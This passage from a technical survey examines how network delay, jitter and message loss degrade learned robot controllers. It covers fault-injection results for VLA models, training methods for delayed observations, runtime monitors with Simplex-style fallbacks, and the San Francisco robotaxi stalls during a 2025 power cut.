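A failure found in a campaign is useful only if the fault that caused it can occur in practice. Hè and colleagues point out that a search that changes a controller's inputs directly can create impossible combinations, such as massive packet loss on a network with no congestion. Changing the link instead, and letting the simulator calculate the inputs, mostly avoids this problem. The tester still has to set limits, for example on the length of an outage, and limits that are too tight may exclude real faults, such as a long outage caused by a forklift parked in front of the antenna.

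Simulator error can hide real failures as well as produce false ones. Suppose the real warehouse robot brakes at only 1.5 m/s² on a dusty floor, not the simulated 2 m/s². It then needs 1.33 m to stop, and even without a lost message it can drive another 0.2 m before it reacts, so it would hit the person 1.5 m ahead. In the simulator, the robot would stop safely in this case, and only the runs with four lost messages would fail. It is therefore worth repeating a failed run on the real robot, with a foam dummy instead of a person, before changing the planner.

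The share of failures in a campaign also doesn't measure how often the robot will fail in use. DriveFI's 82% is a share of faults the search had already selected as critical, and ComFASE's 53% depends on the grid. If Malik and colleagues had added many delays below 0.2 seconds, the percentage would probably have been lower for the same platoon. To estimate a failure rate, a tester also needs to know how often each fault occurs and how often it coincides with a dangerous situation. In the warehouse, gaps of four or more messages are over 100 times as frequent when losses come in bursts as when they are independent, at the same average loss rate, so the collisions these gaps cause could also be over 100 times as frequent.

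## What delay and loss do to learned controllers, and what training changes

Results published in 2026 seem to conflict on how much delay a learned controller can tolerate. One robot kept working with two extra seconds of delay, while other models' success rates fell by up to 48 percentage points when their images were only a quarter of a second old. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the robot does while it waits for new data, and some comes from other problems that occur at the same time, such as a bumped camera.

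### A rotated camera and a slow model

In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) tested π0.5, a newer relative of the VLA model π0, under two faults at once. They used ten tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop exercises. In each task, a robot arm picks up a black bowl and places it on a plate. They rotated the camera facing the table by up to 60° and delayed the model's output by up to 400 ms. Each of the 20 combinations of rotation and delay used the same 200 episodes, with the same starting positions and random numbers, for a total of 4,000 episodes.

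An episode had a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 N (about the weight of 15 kg). The results table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Camera rotation | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 30° | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 17.5 |
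| 45° | 6.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 60° | 21.5 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 37.5 | 58.5 |

A delay of 400 ms adds 3.5 points with the camera in its usual place and 37 points with the camera rotated by 60°.

Even in the column without delay, the model sometimes acts on old images. It plans 50 movements at a time and makes a new plan after carrying out ten, which takes half a second. The last movement before a new plan therefore relies on an image that is 450 ms old, and any delay adds to that.

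### The interaction contrast

To measure how much worse two faults are together than separately, Liu and Thapa Magar use the interaction contrast. If $R(E,C)$ is the violation rate with camera rotation $E$ and delay $C$, the contrast is

$$I_{E,C} = R(E,C) - R(E,0) - R(0,C) + R(0,0)$$

It is zero if the two effects simply add up. For 60° and 400 ms,

$$I = 0.585 - 0.215 - 0.080 + 0.045 = 0.335$$

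Adding the separately measured effects of each fault would have given a predicted violation rate of 25% of episodes. The actual rate was 33.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 25 to 43 points). This gap ranged from 5 to 70 points across the ten tasks, and was already 16.5 points at a delay of 200 ms. The model takes 221 ms to compute one plan on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, so a robot with that card would have roughly this problem even without a network.

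The 400 ms delay multiplied the violation rate by about 1.8 with the normal camera, 5.9 at 45° and 2.7 at 60°. The first factor is rough, since it is based on 9 and 16 episodes, but the interaction does not seem to depend on whether rates are compared by differences or ratios. Differences alone would not establish this, because a delay that doubled every violation rate would also produce a positive contrast.

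Two faults that are harmless alone can together make the warehouse robot hit someone. Suppose a person steps out 1.7 m ahead. The robot needs 1 m to brake on a clean floor and 1.33 m on a dusty one. Before braking, it travels up to 0.2 m if every message arrives and up to 0.5 m if three are lost. With either fault alone it stops in time, but with both it may need 1.83 m.

| | Clean floor | Dusty floor |
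|---|---|---|
| No message lost | 1.20 m | 1.53 m |
| Three messages lost | 1.50 m | 1.83 m |

Only the combination of dust and lost messages leads to a collision, so the contrast is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. Dust adds 0.33 m and lost messages add 0.3 m, whether or not they occur together, but the person gets hurt only when the total distance exceeds 1.7 m. A tester who tried dust with a perfect link, and then a bad link on a clean floor, would see no collision in either test and would approve the robot.

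Liu and Thapa Magar explain their own result in the same way. Let $F(x)$ be the share of episodes in which the safety margin is smaller than $x$. If the camera uses up $u_E$ of the margin and the delay uses up $u_C$, then

$$R(E,C) = F(u_E + u_C)$$

The contrast is positive as long as $F$ curves upwards, which it does when few episodes have very small margins. But if one fault alone causes violations in most episodes, the second can't add many more, and the contrast may be negative even though the combination is still the most dangerous condition. The contrast is therefore useful for finding faults that need to be tested together, but the violation rate shows how bad the result is.

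Part of the increase in violations at 60° came from the robot failing more often. An episode ends early if the robot succeeds and otherwise runs for 14 seconds, so a failing robot has more time to knock things over. The delay raised the number of failed episodes from 85 to 188 out of 200. If the share of failures with a violation had stayed at 44%, the extra failures alone would account for about 60% of the additional violations. The rest came from failures becoming more dangerous, as that share rose to 62%.

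Liu and Thapa Magar had also expected delay to do the most harm where the model's successive plans already disagreed. This was true when they compared camera angles, but not among episodes from the same angle. Across all angles, delay raised the violation rate by 19 points in the least stable third of episodes and by 16 and 25 points in the other two thirds. Unstable plans are therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular episode will go wrong.

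Liu and Thapa Magar simulated a slow model, not a radio link. They paused the simulator while the model computed and gave the model images of a fixed age. A link with a constant 400 ms delay would have much the same effect, but a real link would add jitter and loss. The 33.5-point figure also comes from one model and one set of tasks, so it can't be applied to a warehouse. The test design can still be used there, and it would take little work to test combinations of message loss with floor grip or camera position in the same way.

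### Waiting for data and acting on old data

In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a VLA model on a real ALOHA robot and found that delaying each computed action chunk by up to two seconds had almost no effect.

| Added delay | 0 ms | 150 ms | 330 ms | 530 ms | 1,000 ms | 2,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 10 episodes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The robot finished each chunk of movements, then stood still until the next one arrived. Hardly anything in the scene moved in the meantime, so a two-second-old image was still accurate. The delay slowed the robot, but the success rate does not measure time. Ten episodes is also a small sample. Even if all ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 72%.

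Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they tested another robot arm, which moved cups, with four different computers. With the fastest computer, the round trip to the model took 0.11 seconds and the arm succeeded 15 times out of 20. With the slowest, the round trip took 3.65 seconds and the arm spent 73% of its time waiting, but it still succeeded 14 times out of 20. All failures occurred when the arm released the cup.

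Moving for a long time without a new image harmed performance more than standing still for two seconds. In a simulation, Nguyen and colleagues varied how many movements the robot made from each chunk of 50 before it took a new image. Even without any network delay, it succeeded in 98% of episodes with 16 movements, 80% with 32 and 38% with all 50. More frequent images did not always help, since the robot succeeded in 82% of episodes with a single movement per image.

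*HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about software that redraws the image from a displaced camera as the original camera would have seen it, but it also directly compares waiting with acting on old data. In one test, the robot held its position for 0.25 seconds each time it asked the model for a new plan. In another, the robot never stopped, and the model received images and joint positions that were 0.25 seconds old.

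With displaced cameras, holding still changed the success rate by between -3.7 and +1.2 points, though Lyu and colleagues tested this only with the image correction. Acting on old data lowered the success rate by 38 to 70 points with the correction and 15 to 48 points without it. For example, π0 with corrected images completed 78.3% of the longer tasks without delay, 77.3% when it held still and 26.5% when it acted on old data. The corrected models could drop further because they started from higher success rates.

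These losses are much larger than those in Liu and Thapa Magar's experiment with a normal camera, where a 400 ms delay reduced success only from 97% to 91.5%. A plan based on the arm's position 0.25 seconds ago begins with movements that the arm has already made. One reason for the difference is that Lyu and colleagues let the arm repeat these movements, while Liu and Thapa Magar skipped to the movement that was due. The displaced cameras probably account for much of the rest. With a camera rotation of 45°, a 200 ms delay reduced the success rate of Liu and Thapa Magar's robot by almost 30 points, even though it skipped the outdated movements.

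| Experiment | Delay | Behaviour during the delay | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2,000 ms | Stands still | None visible in ten episodes |
| Lyu and colleagues, displaced camera | 250 ms | Stands still | -3.7 to +1.2 points |
| Lyu and colleagues, displaced camera | 250 ms | Keeps moving and repeats old movements | -15 to -70 points |
| Liu and Thapa Magar, normal camera | 400 ms | Keeps moving and skips old movements | -5.5 points |
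| Liu and Thapa Magar, camera rotated by 60° | 400 ms | Keeps moving and skips old movements | -51.5 points |

The warehouse robot can't simply adopt the safest row. An arm at a table can stop within a few centimetres, but the robot needs a metre to stop from 2 m/s, and people keep walking around it after it stops. "Tolerates two seconds of delay" therefore describes an arm that is allowed to wait in a quiet scene, and a test report should include those conditions.

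### Keeping a current image on the robot

A robot can also keep moving on old instructions if it has something newer to correct them with. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* presents such a system, CloudEdgeVLA. A large model on a remote computer receives images over the link and returns a numerical summary of the task. A small network near the robot combines the latest summary with a current camera image and computes the movements. It never waits for the link. (This is also a form of redundancy, since some of the sensing survives an outage.)

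The training prepares the system for old summaries. For each moment in a demonstration, the large model summarizes the current image and, separately, one that is up to 20 time steps older. The small network always receives the current image and has to produce the same correct movement with either summary. Features that depend on the arm's exact position are then of little use in the summary because they may be out of date, while the object's identity and the goal remain valid.

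The researchers compared CloudEdgeVLA with VLASH on a real arm that had to put a toy bear into a box. VLASH allows for delay by calculating where the robot will be when the new movements begin. In half of the trials, someone moved the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. Each figure is the number of successes in ten trials.

| Added round trip | CloudEdgeVLA, target fixed | CloudEdgeVLA, target moved | VLASH, target fixed | VLASH, target moved |
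|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 400 ms | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000 ms | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

With ten trials per cell, a difference as large as nine against six would occur about 30% of the time by chance if the two systems were equally good. Nine against three would occur about 2% of the time, and eight against zero less than 0.1%. The advantage at 1,000 ms is therefore very unlikely to be chance for this task, while the advantage at 400 ms is convincing only when the target moves. That fits the explanation, because VLASH can predict the robot's own motion but not somebody else's.

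In simulation, the researchers also tested the current image and the training separately, delaying the large model's images by a random 1 to 10 steps. OpenVLA-OFT, the model on which CloudEdgeVLA builds, succeeded in 3.6% of episodes with only the delayed images. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 84.6% with a current image but no training on old summaries, 80.6% with the training but no current image, and 94.2% with both. Either measure alone recovers most of the loss. A designer who can't retrain the large model may therefore recover much of the lost performance with a camera on the robot, provided there is a small network that can use its images.

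Ding and Eskandarian's controller for remotely driven cars divides the work similarly. Its small network runs on the vehicle, so it does not have to wait for the driver's late commands.

### Decision problems with delayed observations

Training usually assumes that the controller sees the current state. In reinforcement learning, the standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a controller that knows the current state can ignore the past. With a delay of $d$ steps, the controller sees only the old state $s_{t-d}$, and the best action depends on what the robot has done since then. For example, the warehouse robot might receive a 200 ms old picture showing a rack 1 m ahead. How much room it has left depends on whether it has been braking or accelerating since the picture was taken.

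The classic solution is to add the recent actions to the state:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\; a_{t-d},\; a_{t-d+1},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1})$$

From the old state and everything the robot has done since, the controller can work out the present as well as anyone can without newer data, so $x_t$ behaves like an ordinary state again. The cost is the number of combinations. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ possible actions, there are

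$$|S| \cdot |A|^d$$

extended states. If the warehouse robot can choose among five commands, a delay of four steps multiplies the number of states by 625, and a delay of ten steps by almost ten million. Purves and Liò cite a proof by Walsh and colleagues that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

A neural network does not store a list of states, so including the ten most recent commands only adds ten inputs. The training data must still cover enough combinations of those commands, but physical systems are often easier than the worst case. For a robot driving straight ahead, the controller needs to know the distance travelled since the last image was taken, and many sequences of commands produce the same distance. However, the commands contain no information about other people's movements, so the controller cannot use them to calculate where a person has turned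 in the last 200 ms.

A random delay makes the problem harder because $d$ changes from message to message. Purves and Liò note that the best controller may then need the whole history. A time stamp on each message helps, since the controller can at least compute how old the data is.

Delay also interferes with learning. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* that the learning algorithm may credit the wrong cause if it treats an action computed from an old state as a response to the current one. In their system, a large VLA model proposes several action chunks from an old image, and a small, fast network adjusts them using the latest one. A third network estimates how likely each version is to succeed and selects the best. Average success on four fast tasks, such as balancing a ball and kicking one in table soccer,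 rose from 42% to 97% with at most ten minutes of practice on the robot. The 55-point gain reflects both the faster reaction and the ordinary benefit of practice, so it does not measure the harm done by delay alone.

*Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) uses the extended state for the same purpose. A small network steers a large model, π0, and receives the old state, the actions the robot will carry out while π0 computes, and a newer image taken partway through the computation. The network can use the newer image because π0 spends about the first two thirds of its computing time on images and language, and the network influences only the last third. Zhu and colleagues report that the robot learns under delays where standard reinforcement learning fails completely.

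*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training without adding a second network to correct the movements. If the robot continues with its old plan while the model computes a new one, it never carries out the first few movements of the new plan. The method therefore draws a random delay during training and ignores errors in the movements that would arrive too late. The model learns only from errors in the movements the robot would carry out, and one model can handle a range of delays.

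### Training on a bad channel

The fixes so far mostly address delay. Purves and Liò also trained controllers with jitter and loss, in a system called CALF. Their main test was CartPole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole by moving left or right. The controller earns one point for every step until the pole tips over or the cart leaves its track, up to a maximum of 500. A small Raspberry Pi computer simulated the cart, a desktop computer ran the controller, and the messages between them crossed a real network. Purves and Liò simulated degraded Wi-Fi by using netem to add delay, jitter and loss.

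Purves and Liò trained one group of controllers without a communication network, one with a fixed delay of 50 ms and one with the full channel model for normal Wi-Fi (30 ms latency, 10 ms jitter and 2% loss). Every controller received several recent observations at once so that it could estimate speed and allow for delay. They repeated each training ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average score and standard deviation across the ten controllers in each group.

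| Training | No network | Simulated Wi-Fi | Ethernet | Normal Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 495 ± 7 | 310 ± 48 | 288 ± 62 | 173 ± 71 | 92 ± 54 |
| Fixed 50 ms delay | 482 ± 11 | 468 ± 16 | 425 ± 32 | 348 ± 49 | 218 ± 58 |
| Full channel model | 476 ± 9 | 472 ± 13 | 458 ± 22 | 442 ± 27 | 378 ± 41 |

Controllers trained without a network scored an almost perfect 495 points in the simulator when tested without one, but fell to 92 on degraded Wi-Fi, a loss of 81%. Controllers trained on the full channel model scored slightly lower without a network, at 476, but fell only to 378 on degraded Wi-Fi, a loss of 21%.

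The result was similar but weaker in MiniGrid, a simulated puzzle in which the controller has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On degraded Wi-Fi, controllers succeeded in 44% of episodes without network training and 74% with the full model. The loss was probably smaller because nothing in the puzzle falls over when a command arrives 80 ms late.

The Ethernet cable had a latency of 2 ms and lost no messages, yet the score of the controllers without network training fell from 495 to 288, about half of the total fall to 92. These controllers scored slightly higher on simulated Wi-Fi, which had 15 times the latency. Something other than the network conditions must have contributed, perhaps the timing of the Raspberry Pi or the fact that a separate computer now ran the simulation. Network training helped with this problem too. The results are good evidence that training with disturbed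 communication makes a controller more robust, but weaker evidence that Wi-Fi caused the entire loss.

### Is jitter worse than constant delay?

Purves and Liò conclude that jitter and loss are more harmful than constant delay. They base this partly on a second experiment, in which they trained controllers with one kind of fault at a time and tested them all on degraded Wi-Fi.

| Training fault | Score on degraded Wi-Fi |
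|---|---|
| None | 92 ± 54 |
| Fixed delay of 50 ms | 275 ± 52 |
| Random extra delay | 315 ± 47 |
| 10% loss | 308 ± 49 |
| Full channel model | 378 ± 41 |

The three single faults are too close to rank. Random delay beats fixed delay by 40 points, but with ten controllers in each group, the standard error is about 22 points. For loss, the advantage is 33 points, with a standard error of about 23. Either difference could well be chance. The full model's advantage over any single fault is clearer.

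Training with a fixed 50 ms delay also appears in both tables, with scores of 218 in the first and 275 in the second. The test conditions are the same, and Purves and Liò do not explain the 57-point gap. It is larger than either of the differences the ranking depends on.

Purves and Liò drew the random delay from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40 ms and replaced negative values with zero. This left an average delay of about 16 ms, so the random delay wasn't pure jitter. The fixed delay of 50 ms was well below the 80 ms of the degraded Wi-Fi, while the 10% loss matched the test exactly. A fixed delay of 80 ms might have done better.

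The experiment also differs from the conclusion in that it measures which fault is most useful in training, not which does most harm. Measuring harm would require testing a finished controller with delay, jitter and loss separately. The results still support the practical advice to train with all three. They also support training with lost messages, since controllers trained with loss alone, without any added delay, scored more than three times as high as the untrained controllers.

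Purves and Liò did not include a conventional controller, although balancing a pole is a textbook exercise for one. Including one would have shown how much of the fall from 495 to 92 comes from learning and how much from the task. Hè and colleagues made a direct comparison for network traffic. In their tests, the learned controller Sage nearly matched the conventional ones on ordinary recordings but fell far behind in the worst conditions. Whether robots show the same pattern is an open question, but it is plausible, since there is no particular reason to expect a learned controller to behave well in conditions that its training never contained.

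### Beyond the trained range

Performance seems to decline gradually when conditions are moderately worse than in training. The controllers that Purves and Liò trained on the model of normal Wi-Fi scored 442 on real normal Wi-Fi and 378 on degraded Wi-Fi, with more than twice the latency and five times the loss. CloudEdgeVLA, trained with delays of up to 20 steps, averaged 88% success in simulation with random delays of up to 20 steps and 73.5% with delays of up to 40. But half of the delays in the second test were still within the range used in training.

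Independent losses almost never produce long outages in training. At 2% loss, a gap of four or more messages occurs about once in 6.4 million messages. Purves and Liò's simulator manages roughly 50,000 steps an hour with a simulated network, so a controller would practise for more than five days, on average, before it met one. On the bursty warehouse link, with 10% loss and an average burst of five messages, the robot would meet one every five seconds. Training with the Gilbert-Elliott model instead of independent losses would expose the controller to these gaps with almost no extra work.

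Training on each fault separately may also leave a controller vulnerable to combinations of faults. The demonstrations used to adapt π0.5 to LIBERO contained neither rotated cameras nor delayed movements, although Liu and Thapa Magar could not check whether the model's earlier training included other camera angles. They expect training on both faults to reduce the effect of each, but leave open whether the interaction would disappear. By their argument, it would probably shrink but remain, because each fault would still use up some of the safety margin. Repeating the 4,000 episodes with a retrained model would answer the question for this case.

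Training does not help once the data is too old to be useful. CloudEdgeVLA acknowledges that a long disconnection can invalidate even the general description of the task, and it calls for time stamps and a local fallback. For example, a warehouse robot that has learned to drive well through three lost messages still needs a separate mechanism to stop it after thirty.

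## Runtime monitoring and fallback

Stopping the robot after thirty lost messages requires a runtime monitor, which checks the system during operation, and a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the monitor detects a fault. Some monitors check only the messages, while others read signals inside the neural network. Each kind misses faults that another would catch, so a system with a sophisticated monitor still needs a simple one.

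### The longest tolerable data age

The safety layer already rejects damaged and misaddressed messages, and its timeout limits the wait for the next valid one. How long that wait may be depends on what is in front of the robot. Suppose the last picture shows a rack at distance $d$, and the robot drives towards it at speed $v$. By the time the data has reached age $A$, the robot has covered $vA$. Braking at a deceleration $b$ takes another $v^2/(2b)$, so the robot stops in time if

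$$vA + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A \le \frac{d - v^2/(2b)}{v}$$

With a tall load, the warehouse robot may be able to brake at only 1 m/s², half the rate assumed so far. It then needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. For a rack 3 m away, the longest tolerable data age is

$$\frac{3 - 2}{2} = 0.5\ \text{s}$$

On the bursty link, with 10% loss in bursts that average five messages, a watchdog set to 0.5 s would stop the robot about 190 times an hour. It would still be slightly too lenient if it restarts whenever a message takes effect, because it doesn't count the 50 ms the message has already taken, so the robot may start braking 10 cm too late. A monitor that counts from when the picture was taken reacts one lost message earlier and stops the robot about 240 times an hour, or every 15 seconds.

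The robot will not hit the rack, but it is useless if somebody has to release it after every stop. If it restarts by itself, each stop still takes at least two seconds, which adds up to at least eight minutes an hour.

A fixed limit of 0.5 s assumes that there is always a rack 3 m ahead. With 10 m of free aisle in the last picture, the formula allows 4 s, and bursts that long almost never occur in this channel model. Close to a rack, driving more slowly has a similar effect:

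| Speed | Braking distance | Longest tolerable data age, rack 3 m away | Stops per hour on the bursty link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 0.5 s | 242 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.13 m | 1.25 s | 8.5 |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.5 s | 0.03 |

The last figure is too optimistic because the model makes long outages too rare. Driving at 1 m/s all day would also cause more delay than the stops do, so the robot should slow down only near obstacles.

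The formula does not protect people who move. If a person 3 m away walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, even perfectly fresh data comes too late, because the robot takes two seconds to stop and the person covers 3 m in that time. Somebody who steps into the aisle after the last picture does not appear in the data. A fresh message can also contain a wrong position.

### Checking positions against physics

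A monitor can catch some wrong positions by comparing each one with a prediction. If the wheel sensors show the robot has driven 0.1 m since the last update, a rack that was 3.0 m away should now be 2.9 m away. A substitute zero would mean the rack had moved almost 3 m in 50 ms. If nothing in the warehouse moves faster than 3 m/s, a position can differ from the prediction by at most 0.15 m plus the measurement error, and the monitor can discard any position that differs by more.

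This check gets weaker as the link gets worse. After ten lost messages, two received positions are 550 ms apart. A person could run 1.65 m in that time, so the monitor has to accept errors of up to that distance.

The monitor also misses errors that are physically possible. Suppose a robot is driving toward a rack at 2 m/s when its camera software freezes and keeps reporting an obstacle 3 m ahead, in messages that are valid and appear fresh. The monitor can't distinguish these messages from reports of a person walking ahead of the robot at the same speed, so the robot may drive into the rack. Comparing the reports with a map of the racks would expose the error, because the distance to a fixed rack should shrink as the robot approaches. No such comparison helps when the camera software never detects a person, because there is no reported position to check.

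### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor estimates whether the network's input differs from its training data. One method, the deep ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting weights and compares their outputs. The networks usually agree on inputs that resemble their training data and disagree more on others. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods can flag unreliable outputs but provide no deterministic guarantee of safety.

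A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs is weak against communication faults mainly because old data looks normal. An image of an empty aisle from 400 ms ago is as ordinary as a current one, so all the networks in the ensemble will probably agree on the same outdated path. A zero substituted for missing data is more likely to trigger the detector, unless the developers have trained the network on such zeros, as they should if it is going to receive them.

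False alarms are a problem too. The detector may react to a new type of pallet that the planner can handle. At 20 updates a second, a detector that wrongly rejects one input in a thousand raises 72 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce them but also delay the reaction to a real fault.

### Predicting failure from inside the model

Some detectors use a model's internal signals to predict whether it will fail at its task. Liu and Thapa Magar name two for VLA models, SAFE and VLA-FAIL. In their experiment, a related signal called action instability (disagreement between successive plans) did not identify which episodes a delay would harm.

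Their detailed results suggest a reason. With the camera rotated by 60°, a delay of 400 ms raised the failure rate by 70 and 76 percentage points in the two more stable thirds of the episodes, but by only 9 points in the least stable third. The totals imply that at least 49 of the 67 least stable episodes failed even without the delay, so the delay could cause few additional failures. Instability therefore seems useful for detecting robots that are already in trouble, but a monitor that checked only for instability would miss the robots that are doing well, which a bad link harms most.

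Liu and Thapa Magar measured each episode's instability in the run without delay, so they did not quite test a working monitor. Average instability rises during a delay (from 1.29 to 1.81 on their scale at 60°), so a monitor that measured it then might do better.

They propose a monitor that estimates the probability of a safety violation within the next $H$ steps:

$$r_t = P(\text{violation within } H \mid z_{0:t})$$

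Here $z_{0:t}$ is everything recorded up to time $t$ about the surroundings, the model, the computer and the robot's movements, including latency and data age. They would test the detector on tasks and camera angles not used in its training, and compare it with one that reads only the model's signals. This is still a plan, but it makes sense for a bad link because data age is easy to measure and may not show up in the model's internal signals.

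### The Simplex architecture

When a monitor raises an alarm, another controller has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, a learned or otherwise unverified controller runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. Verified decision logic monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover it.

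In the warehouse, the simple controller applies the brakes. Every 50 ms, the decision logic checks whether the robot could still stop in time if it drove on for another 50 ms. If not, the robot brakes immediately. The safety argument then covers only the decision logic, the brakes and their data, regardless of how the network behaves. This is the independent stopping function from the discussion of learned controllers, with a precise rule for when it acts.

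The decision logic still has to know where the obstacles are. Perception Simplex, an earlier design from the same group, gives it a separate detector that uses lidar and a conventional algorithm. The detector doesn't identify objects, but it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + c$$

where $k$ and $c$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Low obstacles are therefore certain to register only at short range, and this range limits the safe speed. In the simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the lidar scanned twice a second, so a scan could be half a second old before the next one replaced it. If the warehouse robot had such a lidar with a guaranteed range of 3 m, the data-age formula would limit it to 2 m/s, even with no processing delay.

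Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it responds to anything close enough, including a parked car in the next lane.

### Letting learned output into the safety layer

Synergistic Simplex tries to avoid such unnecessary stops by letting the learned system and the safety layer exchange information. (The safety layer here is the verified detector and controller, not the protocol software at the ends of a link.)

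In one approach, the safety layer lets the learned planner revise an unsafe movement before braking. It sends back the constraint that the movement violates, for example the position of a missed obstacle, and the planner may then propose another movement. If the new movement passes the check, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. The second attempt doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the vehicle never carries out an unchecked movement, but the extra round of planning must fit into the time available.

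According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning output. They argue that it may use such output provided that the function producing it is independent of the function the safety layer guards, meaning that no chain of data leads from either function to the other.

Under this condition, a safety layer that guards the obstacle detector may use the learned lane detector, but not the software that prepares images for the obstacle detector. A fault in that software could make the detector miss an obstacle and also give the safety layer wrong information about it. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether the safety layer could use functions that depend on the obstacle detector's output, such as the planner, because their proof doesn't cover the loop this would create.

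Given the lane boundaries, the safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. To test this in the simulator CARLA, Bansal and colleagues recorded a driving network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had failed to detect it. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone collided in all ten runs, while both kinds of Simplex stopped in time in every run.

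When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car did not need to brake. The network alone completed all ten routes, Synergistic Simplex completed seven, and Perception Simplex completed one. If the two Simplex designs were equally good, a difference this large between them would occur about 2% of the time. Successful Synergistic Simplex runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. In a different simulator, with an obstacle in the car's own lane, allowing a second proposed movement let the car complete 29 of 39 routes. No experiment combined the two directions.

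The independence condition is weaker than it sounds. It excludes a chain of data between the lane detector and the obstacle detector, but not a common source, and both use the same camera and lidar data. A faulty image could therefore hide an obstacle and also misplace the lane boundary. If both detectors are wrong, the probability that the fault reaches the planner is

$$f_1 \;\;\text{for Perception Simplex}, \qquad f_1 + (1-f_1)\,f_2 f_3 \;\;\text{for Synergistic Simplex}$$

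where $f_1$ is the probability that a wrong lane boundary misleads the planner directly, $f_2$ is the same probability for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ is the probability that the wrong boundary misleads the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case. But if $f_1$ were 0.1, $f_2$ 0.9 and $f_3$ 0.5, the probability would rise from 10% to about 50%. These values are invented, but a delayed image that affects both detectors is exactly the kind of fault a bad link produces.

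The proof also assumes that the sensors deliver correct data on time, and that obstacles stand still or move away. The guarantee therefore does not cover lost or late messages.

### Guarantees when messages are missing

For a guarantee to hold over a bad link, the decision logic has to consider every position an obstacle could have reached since the last picture. If people walk no faster than $w = 1.5$ m/s, a person is somewhere in a circle of radius $wA$ around their last known position, where $A$ is the time since the last picture. The circle grows with every lost message and keeps growing while the robot brakes. The robot may continue only if it could still stop without entering a circle.

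For a person straight ahead, this gives a stricter version of the data-age formula:

$$A \le \frac{d - v^2/(2b) - wv/b}{v + w}$$

At 2 m/s and a distance of 3 m, the limit on data age is negative, which confirms that no data is fresh enough. At 1 m/s the limit is 0.4 s. On the bursty link the data would exceed this limit about 380 times an hour, so a robot that stayed 3 m from a person would have to stop about every ten seconds. Halving the speed almost eliminates unnecessary stops near racks, but not near people.

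This approach makes no assumptions about the neural network and works for any pattern of losses. However, it makes the robot brake for many people who are walking away. The guarantee also depends on the assumed walking speed, so somebody running at 3 m/s can break it. Because the camera doesn't see everyone nearby, the decision logic has to assume that somebody may be about to enter at every edge of the last picture.

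### San Francisco: waiting for an answer

Simplex requires the simple controller to always have a safe action available. For a ground vehicle, the obvious choice is to stop, which is usually right for a single robot in a warehouse. Two robotaxi incidents show that stopping can cause problems when many vehicles do it at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm the decision. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests caused a backlog, and the late answers contributed to congestion.

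CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* mentions 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes text messages in which the mayor said that a stationary car had blocked a fire truck on its way to a fire. The total number of stalled cars is not public because Waymo's lawyer told the state regulator that it was a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

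Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it has about 70 remote staff on duty for its whole fleet. According to a Reuters article in the Cyprus Mail, that fleet has more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each employee on duty. This is plenty as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so that 70 people can give 140 answers a minute. If 200 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. Waymo has not published the real figures, but the queue will grow whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

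Whether the mobile network also failed is less clear. CBS News reports that 5G service went down and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account doesn't mention this and implies that many requests did get through. Both could be true in different parts of the city. It makes little difference to the car whether an answer is late because of a network fault or a backlog of requests waiting for staff.

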